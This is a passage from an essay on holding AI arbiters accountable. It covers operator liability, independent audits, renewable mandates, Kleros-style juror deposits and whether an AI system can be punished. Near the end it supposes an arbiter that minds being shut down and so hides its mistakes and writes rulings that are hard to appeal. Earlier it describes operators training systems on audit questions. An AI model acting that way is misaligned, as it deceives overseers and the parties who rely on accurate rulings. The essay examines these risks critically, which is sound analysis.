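Suppose an improvement to the system costs $2 million and lowers its error rate from 12 per cent to 7, and one error in five is detected. The improvement pays only if it saves the operator at least $2 million in penalties. Over 10,000 cases it prevents 500 errors, of which 100 would have been detected, so the penalty must be at least $20,000 for each detected error. Over 100,000 cases it prevents 5,000 errors, of which 1,000 would have been detected, so a penalty of $2,000 is enough.

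Compensation alone may therefore make a large operator careful but not a small one. If a wrong ruling does $4,000 of harm and the operator repays that sum whenever someone detects the error, the improvement saves the operator $4 million over 100,000 cases but only $400,000 over 10,000. The smaller operator will not buy it, although it would spare the parties $2 million of harm. With these figures, compensation alone makes the improvement worth buying only above 50,000 cases.

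The calculation assumes that the operator cannot change how many errors are detected. With 100,000 cases, a 12 per cent error rate and a $2,000 penalty, the operator pays $4.8 million. The improvement would reduce that by $2 million, which barely covers its cost. But if the operator could halve the detection rate, perhaps by shortening the time allowed for appeals or making the parties keep rulings secret, it would save $2.4 million at almost no cost. A law that makes operators pay for detected errors must therefore also prevent them from controlling the appeal process.

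The figures also leave out the four in five wronged people who never discover the error and so receive nothing. They omit the problems that arose with the arbitrator, such as penalties for correct rulings and a bias towards the side that detects more errors. They also count errors only as a cost, but errors that help a large customer win might earn the operator more in business than it loses in penalties.

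An operator also needs enough money to pay. Abbott and Sarch note that people already use companies with hardly any capital to escape liability, though courts can sometimes make the owners pay. Compulsory insurance would be more reliable. Another model is the American programme that compensates people harmed by vaccines. It requires no proof of fault, and a tax on each vaccine pays for it.

A similar fund for wrong rulings would pay people who could never win a lawsuit, but it could remove the operator's reason to improve. With the same detection rate and $4,000 of compensation, a system with a 12 per cent error rate costs the fund $96 a case, and one with a 7 per cent rate costs it $56. If every operator pays a flat $80, careful operators subsidise careless ones, and none of them saves anything by making fewer mistakes. The charge has to depend on each operator's record, or the operator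 has to pay part of each claim.

Abbott and Sarch also suggest naming a Responsible Person for an AI system, who would be legally required to supervise it and could face criminal penalties for neglecting that duty. They compare this to the American rule that senior executives must vouch for some company filings. They would require the person to be an executive, because a company might otherwise pick a junior employee to take the blame. In a court, the Responsible Person might be the manager who bought the drafting system and set the judge's timetable. This would partly fill Danaher's retribution gap, and it would be fairer than Yamashita's punishment as long as courts convicted people only for their own neglect.

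### Audits with published error rates

Appeals and lawsuits usually depend on someone noticing that a ruling is wrong. An auditor can look for mistakes without waiting for a complaint, by giving the system disputes whose right answers are known and publishing how many it gets wrong.

The test has to be large. A system with a 1 per cent error rate has about a one in 20 chance of making no mistakes in 300 cases. To rule out an error rate of one in 1,000 with the same confidence, an auditor needs about 3,000 cases. An overall error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. Suppose a system gets 50 of 1,000 test cases wrong, and 30 of those mistakes fall among the 100 cases involving tenants whose papers are not in English. The overall error rate is 5 per cent, but it is 30 per cent for those tenants and about 2 per cent for everyone else. The auditor should therefore publish separate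 rates for different kinds of litigant, and say which side each mistake hurt.

Operators can spoil an audit in several ways. An operator that has seen the questions can train its system on them. An operator that chooses and pays its auditor can switch to a more lenient firm, as companies can with arbitrators. And if an operator updates the system a week after the test, the published rate describes a version no longer in use. An audit is much more useful if a public body assigns the auditor, the questions are new and secret, and every new version has to pass before it decides a real case.

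Disputes with known answers also tend to be easier, so the published rate will probably make the arbiter look more accurate than it is. Where several answers are defensible, as with the deduction for the leaking roof, an auditor can't mark any of them wrong. She can still use Volokh's method of changing one detail at a time, for instance by making the homeowner write badly.

The audit by itself penalises no one. It affects the arbiter if an insurer raises the arbiter's premium, a court cancels the arbiter's contract or the parties take their disputes elsewhere. A customer whose telephone contract names the arbiter can do none of these things, however bad the published rate is.

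### A mandate that runs out

A court that buys an AI system may keep using it for years because nobody reconsiders it. If the system's mandate lapsed after, say, three years unless the people subject to it voted to renew it, its supporters would have to make their case again. Voters could act on an audit without proving any particular ruling wrong. The vote would also provide the public authorisation that Lazar requires of those who hold power.

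The result depends heavily on who votes. If 7,000 tenants and 1,000 landlords voted together in a housing court, a system that wrongly favoured tenants could win easily, so its operator would have a reason to favour them. Requiring a majority of each group would prevent this but would let either group block a fair system.

Whether they would block it depends on what happens if the mandate lapses. If the only alternative is a human court with a two-year queue, a landlord owed rent will accept almost any system, and a tenant in arrears may be happy to wait. People can refuse freely only if a working court remains in place, and the public has to pay for that court even in years when it hears few cases.

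Criminal courts would be harder still, because an operator might make its system harsher before a vote, as Pennsylvania's judges did with their sentences. Freezing the system for the whole term would prevent last-minute changes, but the system could still be harsh from the start. The voters could also be citizens drawn by lot who spend a week studying the audit and hearing from people who lost cases. They might be less easily swayed by one notorious crime, but few of them would have been defendants.

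A majority can also renew a system that treats a minority badly, so a mandate can't take the place of an appeal.

### Deposits that reward agreement

An arbiter can also put down a deposit and lose it for ruling badly. Kleros, an online court that runs on the Ethereum blockchain, takes such deposits from human jurors. Lesaege, George and Ast (2021), in *Kleros*, give the example of Alice, who lives in France and hires Bob, a programmer in Guatemala, to build a website. She thinks his work is poor, but a lawyer would cost more than the couple of hundred dollars at stake. Under their contract, the dispute goes to Kleros.

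Chief, a software developer in Nairobi, has deposited 2,000 of the court's tokens to show that he is available. The system picks him and two others at random from almost 3,000 candidates, favouring those who deposited more. The three jurors look at the evidence and vote, and a program sends the money to the winner. Jurors who voted for the winning side get back their deposits and receive a fee, along with part of the deposit of any juror who voted the other way.

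No one checks the jurors' votes against the truth, but Lesaege and colleagues expect jurors to vote honestly because of focal points, the economist Thomas Schelling's term for the answers people settle on when they have to match one another without talking. If thousands of strangers have to say whether it rained in Paris this morning, and each earns money by agreeing with the majority, the easiest answer to agree on is the true one.

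That works less well when the answer is not obvious. In Schelling's best-known puzzle, two people have to meet in New York without arranging a time or place. Lesaege and colleagues give the most common answer as noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel (2026), in *Guessing Is Not Judging*, expect many people to choose noon at Times Square. A focal point depends on who is guessing, so two people with different expectations might fail to meet.

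Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel argue that most disputes that reach an arbiter have no focal point, since the parties would probably have settled if the answer were obvious. Where one does exist, it may be a shared prejudice or a simple rule such as splitting the difference. They call these "phony focal points".

Suppose Chief has read the contract closely and is sure that Bob did what he promised. But the website is ugly, and he thinks each of the other two jurors has an 80 per cent chance of voting for Alice. If he votes for Bob, he has a 36 per cent chance of being in the majority, because he needs at least one of them to do the same. If he votes for Alice, the chance is 96 per cent. His deposit gives him a strong reason to vote against the side he believes is right. Once he has voted for Alice, he also has an outcome stake, because he gains if she wins and loses if Bob does.

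Kleros allows appeals, so a juror also has to consider what a later jury might decide. This helps if later jurors are likely to look more closely, but they too earn money by agreeing with each other. *Forking in effort-intensive Schelling game systems*, a proposal designed for Kleros, defines a "wrong answer" as one that an honest majority would not ultimately select, which means an honest majority cannot be wrong about Bob.

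Eidenmüller and Hochgürtel think these votes should not count as arbitral awards even when they are correct, because predicting what others will say is different from weighing reasons. They make the same objection to Polymarket, a large betting platform that sends disputed bets to a vote in which people with more tokens have more votes. If Alice and Bob agreed to accept the result because they wanted a quick, cheap answer, their agreement could bind them, as it would if they had tossed a coin, but it wouldn't make the answer more likely to be right.

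Deposits for AI arbiters could easily repeat this mistake. Suppose five companies each run an arbiter, all five decide every case, and any company whose system is outvoted loses its deposit. Each company would train its system to predict the other four systems' decisions. Volokh's independently designed programs could check one another only if their makers earned nothing when the programs agreed. A deposit would reward accuracy better if a company lost it for mistakes on an auditor's secret test cases, for which someone has established the right answers by other means.

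### Giving the system itself something to lose

Abbott and Sarch ask whether the law should ever convict an AI system of a crime, using the case of Random Darknet Shopper, a computer program that Swiss police seized in 2015. Artists had given the program $100 in bitcoin a week to spend online, and it had bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The authorities later returned everything except the Ecstasy to the artists.

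Abbott and Sarch think there is a coherent case for punishing AI. Developers and owners would take more care if they could lose the use of a valuable system after its conviction, and victims might feel that the law had recognised the harm done to them. However, the deterrent would act on people, as Abbott and Sarch do not expect existing AI systems to respond to punishment. They also worry that a system with enough legal standing to face trial would gradually acquire rights. They ultimately oppose punishing AI because stricter duties for the people responsible and wider civil liability would bring most of the same benefits.

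It is also unclear whether anything a court could do to an AI system would be a punishment. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defined punishment as involving pain or other consequences "normally considered unpleasant". Abbott and Sarch point out that prison is still a punishment for someone who wants to be there, as the Norwegian mass murderer Anders Breivik did. So perhaps a punishment only has to damage someone's interests, whether or not it feels bad. The philosopher Philippa Foot thought a living thing can do well or badly according to what its kind needs, and one could say something similar of a system built to perform a function. But Joel Feinberg held that a being without at least rudimentary awareness has no interests of its own.

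On Feinberg's view, nobody can punish a system that lacks awareness. On Foot's view, retraining that makes an arbiter more accurate helps it perform its function, so it is more like medical treatment than a fine. Shutting the system down is a better candidate for punishment, but a court would also shut down a blameless system when a better one became available. The court would also have to decide what to shut down. If one model is deciding 500 cases at once and gets one badly wrong, that model also made the other 499 rulings.

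If someone built an arbiter that did mind being shut down, the threat would work for anyone able to make it, such as a ministry that controlled the off switch. The arbiter would also have a reason to conceal its mistakes, perhaps by writing rulings that are hard to appeal. It would lose the disinterest that was its main advantage over a human judge. Sparrow adds that if a machine could truly be punished, people who punished it and later found it innocent would have seriously wronged it and would owe it compensation. The court would then have duties to its own arbiter as well as to the parties.

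A developer could instead try to build an arbiter that avoids being wrong, whether or not anyone would notice. Such a system might mark its own doubtful rulings for review, which an arbiter afraid of being caught would not do. The developer could aim for this in training and testing without giving the system anything to lose.

### Which consequences the substitutes can replace

Performance sanctions are the easiest to replace. They exist to make arbiters careful and to remove bad ones, and neither purpose requires the arbiter to suffer. An operator that pays for errors has a reason to prevent them, and an auditor can identify a bad system in time for voters or officials to remove it. Moral burden is harder to replace. Of these arrangements, only an appeal to a human judge makes anyone feel the seriousness of a ruling, and she can feel it only in the cases that reach her.

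Reciprocal exposure is the hardest to replace, because it concerns who is judging. A renewable mandate comes closest, since the people who renew the system have to live under its rulings. The law could also send the directors' own disputes to the system their company runs, but they would then control the arbiter in their own case. A human judge avoids this problem because another judge hears her case, and the directors' disputes could likewise go to a competitor's system. Even then, the directors would be exposed but the arbiter would not, so the tenant still could not say that whoever judged her might one day be a party to a dispute like hers.

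| Arrangement | Outcome stake | Performance sanction | Reciprocal exposure | Moral burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appeal to a human judge | Adds none if the judge has none | Corrects the ruling but penalises nobody | Partial: the appeal judge lives under the same law | Possible, but only in cases that someone appeals |
| Operator liability with insurance | May favour the side that detects more errors | Strong substitute if errors come to light and premiums follow the record | None for the arbiter; the directors live under the same law but do not judge | None |
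| Audit with published error rates | Adds none if the auditor is independent | Finds bad systems, but someone else must act | None | None |
| Renewable mandate | May favour the larger group of voters | Replaces removal from office | Partial: the voters are subject to the system | Slight: voters choose the arbiter but decide no case |
| Deposit lost for disagreeing | Creates one as soon as a juror votes | Penalises disagreement, which may not be error | Possible for human jurors, none for AI | Possible for human jurors, no clear claim for AI |
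| Punishing the AI system | May give it an interest in pleasing whoever can shut it down | Doubtful unless the system has interests | None unless it can also be a real defendant | No clear claim |
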